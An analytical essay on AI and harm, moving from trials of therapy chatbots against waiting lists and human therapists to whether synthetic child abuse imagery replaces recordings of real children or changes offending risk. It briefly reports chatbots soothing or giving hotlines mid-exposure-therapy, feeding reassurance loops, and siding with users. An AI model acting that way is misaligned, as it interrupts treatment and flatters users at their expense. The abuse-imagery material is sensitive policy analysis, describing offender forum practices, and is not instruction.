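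Later studies of CBT chatbots show the same split. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pooled ten studies of depression with 1,301 participants and found that chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations compared with control groups. In eight studies of anxiety, the difference was a negligible 0.03. The benefit may also be short-lived, since an earlier review, cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026), found no substantial effect on either condition three months later.

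Reported changes were much larger in the Therabot trial. After eight weeks, users with depression had 51 per cent fewer symptoms on average, users with anxiety had 31 per cent fewer, and people at risk of eating disorders had 19 per cent less concern about weight and body image (Dartmouth). These percentages are drops from the users' own starting scores, and some of the improvement would have happened without the app.

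*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, compared Therabot users with people on a waiting list. This was the right comparison for most of the people in the trial, because almost 75 per cent of the Therabot group were taking no medication and having no other therapy. In the invented example above, though, the same design would show a 3-point gain from the chatbot for every user, including those who lost 3 points by leaving a therapist.

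Jacobson, the trial's senior author, says the results match those of the best outpatient cognitive therapy, but this compares separate studies whose participants differ. Therabot's team recruited volunteers through ads on Meta's platforms, so everyone had chosen to try an app. The team also checked conversations and was ready to step in if someone became suicidal, so the trial tested a chatbot with clinical supervision, which most commercial chatbots don't have.

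Kuta and colleagues asked whether a chatbot needs to be built for therapy. They assigned 147 adults, none in psychiatric treatment, to three weeks of a therapy app called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no intervention. On one depression scale, ChatMind users improved by 0.47 standard deviations more than people with no intervention, and ChatGPT users by 0.44. Neither group clearly improved on another depression scale, on anxiety or on well-being. The trial found no difference between the two chatbots, but with 44 and 60 people in those groups, it would have missed anything short of a large one.

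Participants knew which group they were in, and the control group knew they had to wait three weeks for the app, which could have affected how they rated their mood. Only 39 per cent of the ChatMind group completed all nine sessions, compared with 62 per cent of the ChatGPT group. If a free general chatbot does about as well as a specialised one, anyone with a chatbot could be using "AI therapy", without a doctor's referral or even an intention to seek treatment.

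### A trial against human therapists

The closest test of replacement is a Swedish trial reported in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder* (Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring, 2026). The trial tested a nine-week online course with weekly homework for adults with social anxiety. In such courses, a therapist usually spends about 20 minutes a week writing feedback to each patient. Some participants got feedback written by a person, and others got feedback that a language model had drafted and a psychologist had read. The researchers told half of the people in these two groups the wrong source, to separate the effect of AI feedback from the effect of believing it came from AI. Other participants took the course without feedback or stayed on a waiting list.

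People who took the course improved by 1.23 standard deviations more on average than those on the waiting list. The groups that got AI feedback and human feedback ended up about 0.10 standard deviations apart, a difference that chance could easily produce. Whether people believed their feedback came from AI or a human made no difference either, although beforehand they had rated the treatment as more credible with a human.

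This doesn't prove that the two kinds of feedback are equally good. To show that a new treatment is no worse than an old one, researchers set a margin in advance, and the new treatment passes if the data rule out a shortfall larger than that. Here the margin was 3.3 points on a 68-point scale. The data were compatible with a gap of 3.6 points in one direction or 5.9 in the other, so the AI feedback did not pass. The researchers had planned for 480 participants but stopped early with 263, which left only about a 50% chance of passing even if the two were equally good.

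The trial also replaced only a small part of a therapist's work. The course supplied the treatment, and the feedback was one written message a week. Ten of the 13 therapists were students in their last term of clinical training. A psychologist approved every AI message, though the psychologists never changed one. Switching from an hour a week with an experienced therapist to ChatGPT is a much bigger change than any participant made.

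| Trial | Participants | Comparison | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woebot | College students | Information only | Two weeks | Less depression, same anxiety |
| Therabot | 210 adults with depression, anxiety or eating-disorder risk | Waiting list | Eight weeks | Fewer symptoms |
| Kuta and colleagues | 147 adults not in psychiatric treatment | No intervention, and ChatGPT | Three weeks | Less depression on one scale, same as ChatGPT |
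| Hlynsson and colleagues | 263 adults with social anxiety | Human feedback, no feedback, and a waiting list | Nine weeks | Much better than waiting, no clear difference from human feedback |

Two other comparisons with therapists measured the quality of the replies instead of the patients' health. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), people rated chatbot answers to real questions about as highly as answers written by therapists. Dolan (2026), in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions*, reports that when researchers scored live chatbot sessions on a scale designed for human CBT therapists, the chatbots did well on empathy but badly on adapting techniques to the individual. That weakness is hard to notice in a written answer to a single question because the adapting happens over weeks.

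### Do chatbots send people to therapists?

The best-known evidence that chatbots can bring more people into human care comes from England, where people can refer themselves to the National Health Service's talking therapies. In 2024, Habicht and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine on a chatbot that services had put on their websites to guide people through the self-referral form. It was made by Limbic, where several of the researchers worked. Referrals rose by 15 per cent at services that adopted the chatbot and by 6 per cent at similar services that had not. The increase was especially large among non-binary people and ethnic minorities.

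The chatbot seems to have added about nine referrals for every 100 earlier ones. The services chose whether to adopt it, and a service that buys new software may also be advertising more, so part of the difference could have other causes. But the result is plausible because this chatbot offered no therapy of its own and only made the form easier, so it complements human care almost by design. Limbic's researchers have since run a randomised trial, *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026), on how much people engage with CBT rather than whether they seek it.

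A general chatbot can lead some people to professional care and others away from it. In the KFF poll, 7 per cent of adults had used AI to help decide whether to seek professional care for their mental health, which is nearly half of everyone who had used it for mental health. Some of these conversations will have ended with the chatbot suggesting a therapist, and others with the user feeling well enough not to see one. To find out which is more common, researchers could randomly assign a chatbot to some people who had not yet sought help, then compare the groups' appointments over the next year. Trials that last three to nine weeks are too short to detect a six-month delay in seeking care.

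The same trial would show how many patients drop a therapist they already have, which surveys of people in therapy can't show. *Clients are supplementing therapy with AI* (Balick, 2026) reports that 72 per cent of 300 European therapists said at least one client had talked in a session about using AI for mental health, up from 65 per cent a year earlier. The survey, which came from a platform that connects clients with therapists, shows that using both is common, but clients who have left for a chatbot are no longer in sessions to mention it.

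### Why therapists' caseloads may not show displacement

A therapist with a waiting list can lose clients to a chatbot and still see as many people as before. If a therapist has 25 clients and 60 people waiting, and ten clients leave for a chatbot, ten people from the list can take their places. The therapist still sees 25 people and loses no income.

In the earlier example, the ten who left lose 3 points each, and the ten who got a place gain 6 each because they go from no help to a therapist. The net gain is 30 points. So displacement can do good overall when human care is scarce, provided that other people fill the freed places. If the clinic's funder sees ten people leave and closes ten places, the result is a net loss of 30 points.

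Any fall in caseloads should therefore appear first where therapists have no waiting list, such as in private practices in wealthy cities or at online-therapy companies whose clients pay by the month and can cancel. Even there, a company's accounts would show how many subscribers left but not why, as with OnlyFans performers, and changes in insurance cover or advertising could change the totals just as much. A shorter waiting list would be a more sensitive sign, although it could also mean that people had given up waiting.

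AI could also let each therapist treat more patients. In an online course like the Swedish one, a therapist with ten hours a week can write feedback for 30 people, spending 20 minutes on each. If AI drafted the feedback and the therapist needed only five minutes to read each draft, the same hours would cover 120. A health service could use the extra capacity to clear its waiting list, or it could employ a quarter as many therapists. The choice would depend on its budget rather than on how well the software works.

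### Unsafe replies

A review published in August 2026 found 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots and listed 22 types of harm, according to SmarterArticles' blog post *The Unproven Cure* (2026). The reviewers concluded that nobody knows how common these harms are, or how much invented facts, bias and flattery affect users.

In a study that SmarterArticles also describes, 16 physicians marked 888 chatbot answers to other medical questions, covering internal medicine, women's health and paediatrics. Across the four chatbots tested, they judged between 5 per cent (Claude) and 13.5 per cent (GPT-4o) of the answers unsafe. Newer models have since replaced these four. How much such error rates matter also depends on what people would use instead of a chatbot. A 5 per cent rate is alarming compared with a good doctor, but it might be better than what a frightened person would find on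 a forum.

Making a chatbot more cautious may not make it a better therapist. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* tested four models on 250 scenarios from prolonged exposure, a trauma treatment in which patients repeatedly describe a painful memory until it becomes less distressing. A chatbot that has learned to respond to distress by soothing the user or giving a hotline number could interrupt the treatment at the point where it works.

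Constant comfort is also a problem for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder or severe anxiety, who may ask for reassurance, feel better for a few minutes, and ask again. A therapist would help them resist the urge, but a chatbot answers every time, at any hour. In the Reddit study, people who used AI for reassurance often described this loop, and 14 per cent of all posts mentioned addiction or dependence. Another 12 per cent mentioned worsening symptoms, including rumination, which Fréget also suspected in the French trial of daily personal conversations. Forum posts can't show how common these problems are, because people worried about their use have more reason to post.

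User satisfaction is weak evidence of safety. Among the young people McBain and colleagues surveyed, 92 per cent of those who had sought a chatbot's advice found it somewhat or very helpful, but someone caught in a reassurance loop might well say the same. One Ash user, whose husband used the app for the same dispute, noticed that "AI always sides with the person using the app". *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (Yam, 2026), however, reports that more Americans think chatbots hurt than help people who use them for loneliness, depression or stress, though most respondents had presumably not used one for this.

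A user in danger may also be talking to a chatbot without anyone knowing. In McBain and colleagues' survey, 63 per cent of the young people who had sought advice from a chatbot had told no one. A parent or doctor who doesn't know about these conversations can't notice when they have replaced a request for help.

### Who is likely to gain and who to lose

The evidence for benefit is strongest for adults with mild or moderate depression who have no treatment. They resemble the people in the trials, and a waiting list is the right comparison for them because they would otherwise go untreated. The same applies to someone three months from a first appointment, as long as they keep the appointment. People already in therapy may gain from using a chatbot for a specific task between sessions, such as practising an exercise. In the Reddit study, posts about tasks and goals were much more positive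 than posts about companionship, though patients who were already doing better may have had more energy for tasks.

People who use a chatbot instead of seeing a good therapist are likely to be worse off, since no trial has shown that a chatbot on its own works as well. A well-informed patient may still prefer the chatbot for its price and privacy, and accept a somewhat worse result. The loss is more serious when the patient doesn't know what they are giving up. A teenager with early signs of bipolar disorder may mistake weeks of sympathetic conversation for treatment, when they needed someone to notice the signs and prescribe medication.

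The trials provide the least evidence about the people in most danger. Hlynsson and colleagues excluded anyone with severe depression or a significant risk of suicide, and Kuta and colleagues excluded anyone in psychiatric treatment, but severely distressed people are more likely than other AI users to ask a chatbot for help. An imperfect chatbot that gives the right telephone number could be better than nothing for someone who is suicidal and alone, but it could leave someone much worse off if they would otherwise have called that number or woken a parent.

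The effect of chatbots is hardest to judge for former patients, who make up most of the Ash users. Their ratings suggest that they gave up on therapists before they found a chatbot, in which case it did not replace human care. But people who leave a bad therapist sometimes find a better one, and an app that feels good enough may stop them from looking.

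## Does synthetic abuse imagery replace images of real children?

Some people hope that synthetic abuse imagery will displace recordings of real children, but no study has shown that this is happening. The argument for displacement is better than its critics often allow, though it depends on assumptions that are at best partly true.

### The argument about producers

The best-known version of the argument comes from the US Supreme Court, which predicted in Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition (2002) that virtual images would drive recordings of real abuse from the market. The Court was responding to the government, which had defended its ban by arguing that virtual images promoted the trade in recordings, because the two belonged to the same market and people often exchanged them together. The opinion, as reproduced by FindLaw, calls the government's argument "somewhat implausible".

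The economic argument is that a producer who records abuse needs access to a child and risks a long prison sentence, while one who uses software avoids both. If both can sell their images at the same price, producers motivated by money should choose software. Those who kept recording would also earn less, because cheap synthetic images would lower the price of real ones that look the same. This argument assumes less than the outlet hypothesis because it doesn't require any change in what viewers want.

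The majority argued from incentives and cited no data. Its argument holds only if viewers accept synthetic images, producers work for money, and making the images requires no real child. It also assumes that synthetic images are legally safer, which was the point at issue in 2002 but is no longer true everywhere. According to *Harm without limits* (2026), a report by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse imagery online and gets it removed, all such material is illegal in the United Kingdom however it is made. US prosecutors can use obscenity law against entirely synthetic images, and CSAM laws if a real child is depicted. A seller of synthetic images therefore still risks prison in both countries. Recording abuse remains riskier because the victim may later testify, so producers still have an incentive to switch, but a weaker one than the justices supposed.

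### Do viewers accept the copy?

Protect Children, a Finnish charity, conducted the largest survey of people who look for abuse imagery. The British regulator Ofcom commissioned the survey, and a search engine showed the anonymous questionnaire, instead of results, to people who entered terms related to CSAM. Ofcom's *New research to support global efforts to tackle child sexual abuse* (2026) reports 20,592 responses, with 29 per cent of respondents saying they had viewed AI-generated CSAM and 10 per cent saying they had created it.

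The 29 per cent figure is probably too low. *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report*, a presentation by Soloveva, one of the charity's researchers, says that three in five respondents could not identify AI-generated imagery, so some who said they had never seen any may have been wrong.

That finding also supports the Court's argument, because buyers can't reject synthetic images they can't tell from real ones. But many buyers may still want images of real children, even if they can't tell which images are real. One respondent quoted by Soloveva wrote, "Eventually the novelty wears off and you need to see the real thing." The presentation doesn't show how many others agreed.

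A study of online forums found viewers with the opposite attitude. *AI-produced child sexual abuse material* (Davy, 2024) describes how researchers at Anglia Ruskin University's policing institute searched a database of offender forums for mentions of AI in 2023. They read a sample of the 19,951 results, which included 9,238 posts. Forum members called people who made synthetic images "artists" and hoped the technology would soon make it impossible to tell whether a child in a picture was real. These members seem to regard a perfect copy as an improvement. But a search for "AI" finds people interested enough to write about it, so it would largely miss viewers who ignore or dislike synthetic images.

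If sellers can pass off synthetic images as recordings, even viewers who insist on a real child may end up with synthetic ones. That would help ruin the trade in recordings, as the justices expected. But some of these viewers might instead approach children directly, to be surer that the child is real. NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* says that some buyers already offer to pay a child for images as a "preview" and later pay for abuse in person. NCMEC doesn't attribute this to AI, and the sharp rise in its reports of child trafficking followed a new law that required companies to file them. Still, a study that counted only images for sale would miss any shift from buying images to approaching children.

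The synthetic images in circulation also differ from the recordings they would have to replace. In 2025 girls made up 97 per cent of the children in AI-generated images that the IWF assessed, compared with 77 per cent of victims in abuse images generally. The IWF says that younger boys are more likely than girls to appear in commercially produced abuse material. If so, synthetic images tend not to match the commercial material, to which the profit argument best applies.

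In the IWF's 2025 sample, 65 per cent of AI-generated videos fell into the most severe legal category, compared with 43 per cent of other videos. If a synthetic video replaced a recording of the same kind, counting videos could understate the benefit to children. But the AI-generated videos could instead show material their makers could not get before, and so replace no recordings.

### Do producers work for money?

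The IWF's *2025 Annual Data & Insights Report* counts 15,031 commercial web addresses, about 5 per cent of the pages on which it confirmed abuse material. If synthetic images eliminated all of these commercial pages, the other 95 per cent would remain. The share of abuse recorded for profit could be higher or lower than 5 per cent, because people copy paid images to free pages, and images that abusers made for private use can end up on commercial ones.

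Some abusers record a child for their own use or to gain standing among other offenders. The IWF describes "Olivia", who was abused between the ages of three and eight by someone she trusted, and whose pictures have circulated widely. A person with that kind of access to a child may continue the abuse whether or not anyone would pay for a picture. The profit argument doesn't apply to such abusers, and there seem to be no figures on how many recordings they make.

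The desire for status could still lead some offenders to replace real recordings with synthetic ones. The forum members who admired "artists" gave them the kind of recognition that an offender might otherwise seek by posting new recordings. Someone who would make a recording only for recognition can get it with software instead, without abusing a child. But synthetic images can't replace the abuse for someone who wants to abuse a child and films it only as an extra.

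Children took many of the images of older children themselves, so no producer chose between a camera and software. In 2025 the IWF found 56,179 images showing teenagers aged 14 to 17, and a third were "self-generated" in this way. Other people later leaked some of these pictures or had pressured the child into taking them. The supply of synthetic images has little effect on whether a 15-year-old sends a picture to a boyfriend.

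Extortionists make money by threatening to share sexual images of children rather than by selling them. They obtain a picture of a child, often a teenage boy, and threaten to show it to family or friends unless he pays. NCMEC received an average of 137 reports of financial sextortion a day in 2025, up 37 per cent from 2024. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) cites an analysis in which 11 per cent of the reports with identifiable tactics involved threats using fabricated images. In these cases a fake picture replaces a real one, but the child suffers the same threat. The extortionist also no longer has to trick the child into sending a picture, so more children can become victims.

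A commercial trade in synthetic images exists. GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, describes Operation Cumberland, in which Europol and authorities from 19 countries broke up a network distributing AI-generated material in 2025 and identified nearly 300 users. Operation Torch led to 28 arrests in seven European countries in July 2026. Cumberland's sellers had chosen software, as the justices predicted profit-seekers would. It is unclear whether they would otherwise have sold recordings of real children, and people with no access to a child may have entered the trade only because software made it possible.

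A GI-TOC article concludes that synthetic images will not replace real exploitation and could increase demand for it by attracting new offenders. The fear is reasonable, but the article bases it on the technology's potential and does not measure the trade in synthetic or real images.

### Does the copy need a real child?

The 2002 ruling concerned images made without any real child. The same law also banned altering innocent photographs of real children to make them sexual, but nobody challenged that part, so the Court didn't rule on it. The majority remarked that such pictures "implicate the interests of real children" and so are closer to recordings of abuse. Any defense of today's synthetic imagery based on the ruling therefore has to exclude altered pictures of real children.

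That would exclude a large share of what people view. Among the Protect Children respondents who had viewed AI-generated CSAM, 77 per cent had viewed entirely synthetic images, 64 per cent altered images of real children, and 64 per cent new versions of existing abuse material. At least 41 per cent must therefore have viewed both entirely synthetic images and altered images of real children. These answers depend on respondents knowing what they were looking at, and most said they did not.

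Even when a synthetic image seems to show nobody in particular, the software that made it may have been trained on images of real children being abused. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that a widely used collection of five billion training images contained links to CSAM, a problem its maker has since addressed. Training on existing abuse images doesn't require anyone to abuse another child, so it doesn't by itself defeat the argument about producers, but it does mean that the software was built partly from records of crimes against real children.

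More directly, the forum study found that members learning to make synthetic images asked others to share existing abuse material for "practice". Recordings of real abuse are an input to synthetic images, so producing more synthetic images can raise demand for the recordings. If members request files already in circulation, each extra copy harms the child in it again but leads to no new abuse. If they come to want recordings of new children, that demand might lead to new abuse. The study can't show how often either happens.

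Some offenders also want new pictures of children they have never abused. The IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* says analysts have seen offenders discuss secretly filming children to obtain source material. The IWF has also found AI models that reproduce the likenesses of identified victims, child actors and child sports stars. Offenders have used pictures of the abuse of Olivia, who is now in her twenties, to train models that can produce new ones.

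For a victim like her, a new synthetic image adds to the old recordings instead of replacing them. In a 2017 survey of survivors, cited by the IWF, nearly 70 per cent feared that someone who had seen their images would recognise them, and 30 per cent said this had already happened. Someone can recognise a victim from a fake image with her face as easily as from a recording.

Nobody knows how many children have had their likenesses used in synthetic abuse imagery. NCMEC has identified more than 275 victims since 2023, while GI-TOC repeats an estimate of at least 1.2 million without giving its basis. The gap is so large partly because NCMEC counts only children who have been identified. Children are also reporting more of these images themselves. According to bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026 already exceed* (2026), a British service that helps children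 remove explicit pictures of themselves had received more reports of faked or manipulated ones by October than in all of 2025. Other teenagers make some of these fakes.

Some images are entirely synthetic and based on no identifiable child, and most respondents who had viewed AI material said they had viewed some of these. The argument about producers applies to those images, but not to the whole synthetic market.

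### What the counts show

The IWF publishes the most careful counts, because trained analysts check each item against British law. Its figures for AI-generated material are from *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2024 figure for all confirmed reports is from The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026). The table's figures for still images, and its 2024 figure for all videos, are calculated from the IWF's totals and percentages.

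| What the IWF confirmed | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports containing realistic AI-generated abuse | 193 | 491 | up 154% |
| AI-generated videos | 13 | 3,443 | about 265 times as many |
| AI-generated still images | about 6,990 | about 4,590 | down 34% |
| All reports of abuse material | 291,730 | 311,610 | up 7% |
| All abuse videos | about 42,500 | 63,682 | up 50% |

The IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos in 2025, about 15 per cent more than in 2024. The number of still images fell, while the number of videos rose enormously. IWF analysts think makers may have moved from stills to video as better software became available, so synthetic videos may have partly replaced synthetic stills.

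The number of AI-generated still images found has since risen again. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, reports that the IWF found 6,310 AI-generated images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025. This comparison exaggerates the longer trend because 2025 was a low year for stills, but the first half of 2026 still came close to the total for all of 2024.

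AI-generated material is still a small part of what the IWF sees. The 491 reports are about 1 in 630 of those it confirmed in 2025. One report can contain many files, so the share of videos is a better guide. AI-generated videos equal about 5 per cent of the video total.

Non-synthetic material also grew over the same period. If the total for videos includes synthetic ones, the number of other videos rose from about 42,400 to 60,200, or 42 per cent. If it doesn't, the number of non-synthetic videos rose by half. Reports without AI material rose by nearly 7 per cent. Synthetic imagery has therefore not visibly shrunk the stock of recordings found online.

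Counts of abuse imagery don't show whether synthetic images reduced the number of images of real children compared with what it would have been. Suppose, with invented numbers, that offenders made 1,000 new recordings of real children in one year and 1,100 in the next, after synthetic images arrived. If they would otherwise have made 1,200, the synthetic images prevented 100. If they would have made 1,000, the synthetic images may have caused 100 more. More internet users or an increase in extortion could also raise the amount of both real and synthetic material without either affecting the other.

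The IWF also counts only the material it finds. Its own searches produced 64 per cent of the reports it assessed in 2025, and it warns that its data do not measure global prevalence. It says the number of AI-generated videos it finds depends partly on where its analysts look. Many synthetic images never leave the maker's computer, so no outside organisation can count them. The synthetic share of all the abuse imagery people view could therefore be much higher than 5 per cent.

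Even a perfect count of files in circulation would not measure how much new material is being produced, because offenders post the same recordings again and again. Of the videos that companies reported to NCMEC in 2025, only 28 per cent were unique, and one child's images have appeared more than 1.4 million times in 20 years of submissions. If offenders stopped recording abuse tomorrow, the number of reports might barely change for years. Testing the Court's prediction would require a yearly count of newly made recordings, but the IWF and NCMEC totals do not separate these from old recordings that analysts have just found.

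NCMEC's totals are far larger but harder to interpret. AI-related reports, excluding Amazon's, made up roughly 2 per cent of the 21.3 million reports it received in 2025. NCMEC says that more than 182,000 of these AI-related reports involved offenders possessing, generating or trying to generate synthetic material. Its separate count of users who made or possessed such material is about 7,000. If the two figures use the same definitions, the great majority of the 182,000 were attempts, and an unknown number of them failed.

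### Has anyone measured replacement?

Nobody seems to have measured whether people view synthetic images instead of recordings of real children or in addition to them. *Artificial intelligence and child sexual abuse*, an Australian evidence review from January 2025 (Wolbers, Cubitt and Cahill 2025), found no studies of how offenders use AI. Survey and forum research since then shows that many offenders view or make synthetic images, but not how their viewing of recordings changes.

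The Protect Children survey reached people only while they were searching for CSAM, so it probably missed anyone who had switched entirely to synthetic images made at home and had no reason to search. Its respondents are likely to include people who view both kinds. Participation was also voluntary, which may have favoured people who were troubled by what they were doing. More than 2,200 respondents clicked through to a programme that helps people stop.

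A third of respondents said that CSAM had become harder to find, particularly in the past five years, while 23 per cent said it had become easier and 44 per cent saw no change. If police work and moderation make recordings scarcer, some viewers may turn to synthetic images instead. A researcher who saw fewer recordings and more synthetic images could then credit the software with a decline that police and moderators had caused.

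The survey's figures on AI are also hard to reconcile. Protect Children's *CSAM Perpetrator Research Report* (2026) says that 35 per cent of respondents had viewed or created AI-generated CSAM. Anyone who has created an image has presumably seen it, so the 35 per cent figure should be close to the 29 per cent who had viewed one. The figures probably come from different questions. The report also says that half of the 35 per cent were involved in commissioning or producing the material for profit. That would mean more than one respondent in six had taken part in a paid trade, which is a lot for a product that people can make themselves. The claim deserves caution until other researchers find something similar.

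The IWF observes that people often post synthetic images alongside recordings of real abuse. This confirms the US government's claim to the Supreme Court in 2002 that offenders exchange the two together, but not its claim that one promotes the other. Two kinds of material can circulate together and still be substitutes.

Kerry Smith, the IWF's chief executive, writes that synthetic material is not "a diversion from other forms of abuse imagery". The IWF is right that no evidence supports the claim that it is. But its analysts see only what offenders post, so they can't tell whether synthetic material leads some offenders to download less imagery of real children, or some producers to record less. Their observations are much better evidence of the harm to children whose faces appear in the synthetic images.

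Researchers working with police could get better evidence from offenders' seized devices, where files often carry dates. They could compare how fast people added recordings to their collections before and after they began collecting synthetic images. If additions slowed more than they did for similar offenders without synthetic images, that would suggest replacement. Selection would remain a problem, because an offender might turn to software after getting bored with recordings, and people whom the police catch may differ from the rest. A follow-up survey could also ask the same people about both kinds of material several months apart. Both designs would measure viewing, though, and less viewing would protect children only if it led someone to stop recording abuse.

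### What it costs to tell the images apart

The Court's prediction can come true only if synthetic images are very hard to distinguish from recordings, but that similarity also makes it harder for police to find children who need help. An investigator who sees an unfamiliar child in an abuse image has to find out whether the child is real and, if so, where they are. Ó Ciardha and colleagues warn that checking whether images are synthetic takes time away from cases of ongoing abuse, and that AI editing can erase the background details investigators use to locate a child.

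Automatic matching does little to help analysts with synthetic images. Once analysts have labelled a file, NCMEC's systems recognise every later copy, which leaves staff free to review newer images, where a child may still be in danger. A synthetic image is also new to the system when it first arrives, so it joins the queue that staff most need to review quickly.

Synthetic images can greatly reduce the number of abused children police find, even when they also reduce abuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a police unit receives 1,000 new sets of images a month and can examine all of them. Fifty sets show a child who is still being abused, and the unit finds all 50 children. Synthetic images then cut the number of real sets by a tenth, to 900, which contain 45 such children, but also add 1,000 synthetic sets that nobody can tell from real ones at first sight. The unit can still examine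 only 1,000 of the 1,900 sets, so it finds about 24 children. Five fewer children are abused, but the abuse continues for about 21 whom the police would otherwise have found.

Real units don't pick cases at random, and investigators have other clues, such as chat messages and the suspect's access to children. Synthetic files are also still a small part of the work. NCMEC staff classed 158,000 files as AI-generated over three years, but they labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025 alone. The example therefore shows what could happen if the synthetic share kept growing, not what is happening now.

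Synthetic images are already difficult to recognise. Euronews' *'Infinite violations'* (2026) reports that the IWF classes an image as AI-generated if, for instance, it contains obvious mistakes. As these mistakes disappear, more synthetic images will pass for recordings of real abuse. Analysts can often identify a synthetic image only because they know the child and know that the event never happened, which is impossible with a child they have never seen. The IWF may therefore be undercounting synthetic images and overcounting recordings, which would hide some replacement if there were any.

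It is more dangerous for a company to label a real recording as AI-generated than to label an AI-generated one as real, because police may give the real recording a lower priority and leave a child with an abuser. Ó Ciardha and colleagues think this worry is one reason companies often don't label images at all, which leaves investigators with less information.

In 2002 the US government argued that defendants caught with recordings of real abuse would claim the images were computer-made. Justice Clarence Thomas, who agreed with the result but not all of the reasoning, found this the government's most persuasive argument. He noted that the government could name no case in which this defence had worked. But he thought technology might one day make the laws on real recordings unenforceable, and that Congress should then be free to restrict some virtual images. The majority replied that the government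 may not suppress lawful speech as a way of suppressing unlawful speech.

Europol's operations suggest that part of Thomas's worry was justified. According to GI-TOC, it was hard to establish where seized material came from and whether it was genuine, and this was a significant barrier to identifying both offenders and victims. GI-TOC acknowledges that AI can also help investigators find victims, but gives no figures for how many.

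## Does a synthetic outlet make a person less likely to abuse a child?

Even if synthetic images did not affect the trade in recordings, they might make some people more or less likely to abuse a child. The relevant outcome here is contact offending, which is sexual abuse committed in person, as opposed to viewing or sharing images.

No study appears to have compared how often similar people with and without access to AI-generated sexual images of children go on to abuse a child. The nearest evidence comes from studies of people who own child-like dolls and people who view recordings of real abuse. That evidence is too weak to show whether a synthetic outlet makes abuse more or less likely.

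### The argument for an outlet

In *Pedophilia and Computer-Generated Child Pornography* (2018), written before modern image generators existed, the philosophers Moen and Sterri argue that using dolls, robots or computer-made pictures that involve no real child can be morally acceptable if it makes a paedophile less likely to abuse a child. They hold that sexual contact with a child is wrong because it exposes the child to a high risk of serious harm. But paedophiles don't choose their sexual preference for children, and there is little evidence that anyone can change it at will.

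Moen and Sterri take seriously the objection that simulating abuse could lead to real abuse, since some offenders use pornography to lower their inhibitions beforehand, but they think the evidence points the other way. In an internet survey of men attracted to boys, 84 per cent called erotica a useful substitute for sexual contact. A six-year follow-up of people charged with possessing abuse images found that viewing such images was not in itself a risk factor for contact offending, at least among those who had never committed a contact offence. Moen and Sterri also cite national crime trends, including the Czech figures. They quote James Cantor, a psychologist who works with offenders, who says that men offend "when they feel the most desperate" and that blocking harmless outlets makes them more desperate.

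This evidence does not fully support Moen and Sterri's conclusion that access to such material will probably reduce abuse. Failing to find that viewing images raises risk does not show that viewing them lowers it. Much of the evidence concerns pornography or recordings of real children, and Moen and Sterri assume that some of it carries over to fictional material. They acknowledge that men may misremember or misinterpret their own behaviour. They say they know of no study showing the opposite correlation, but a footnote to that sentence cites the Norwegian broadband study, in which sex crime rose with internet use.

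### The reply

Ó Ciardha and colleagues think generative AI has made this argument outdated. Much of the material now in circulation depicts real children or comes from software trained on their images, so it does not meet Moen and Sterri's condition. Ó Ciardha and colleagues also doubt that the material would calm its users.

Someone with an image generator at home decides how much material to make and how extreme it should be, without the measured doses and supervision of the drug clinics to which supporters sometimes compare a synthetic outlet. Users may develop a tolerance and want stronger material, or eventually real children. They may also tell themselves that nobody is being harmed, which could weaken the moral beliefs and fear of the law that had restrained them. Ó Ciardha and colleagues admit that there is little evidence linking such beliefs to offending.

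They also concede that a carefully controlled synthetic material, distinct from AI-generated abuse imagery, might help some people live without offending. It could not depict real children or be made from representations of them. They leave open whether its purpose would be sexual or more about a need for closeness.

Moen and Sterri similarly suggest legal access for people who register with a psychiatrist, though they worry that many would be too afraid to register. Both sides can therefore imagine a supervised product that involves no real child, but they disagree about the burden of proof. Moen and Sterri would permit such material unless someone gives convincing reasons against it, whereas Ó Ciardha and colleagues want extraordinary evidence before anyone calls it harmless.

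### What each side predicts

*The Motivation-Facilitation Model of Sexual Offending* (Seto, 2017) makes the two positions easier to test. In Seto's model, a sexual offence requires a motivation, something that overcomes restraint, and an opportunity.

The main motivations are an unusual sexual interest (such as an interest in children), a high sex drive, and a strong drive to find new partners. Seto uses the term "facilitators" for things that overcome restraint, which can be lasting traits, such as impulsiveness or an antisocial personality, or temporary states, such as drunkenness, anger or low mood. Opportunity depends on access to a child and on whether another adult is near enough to intervene. A man may be strongly attracted to children and never abuse one because he has good self-control.

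| Part of the model | If the outlet protects children | If the outlet endangers them |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Sexual satisfaction weakens the urge | Repetition strengthens the interest in children |
| Restraint | Less loneliness and distress | Users come to see abuse as less harmful |
| Opportunity | More time alone with the material | Users meet other offenders online, or use the images to groom a child |

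Seto reports that people convicted of image offences are likely to be sexually interested in children, yet many have no known sexual contact with a child. They have fewer antisocial traits than contact offenders and less access to children. The model suggests that restraint already keeps many of them from committing contact offences, so an outlet would prevent few more. It could still do harm if it weakened that restraint.

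An impulsive man with daily access to a child is more dangerous, but he is also less likely to register with a psychiatrist or follow the rules of a supervised programme. The people least likely to abuse a child may therefore use a controlled outlet the most.

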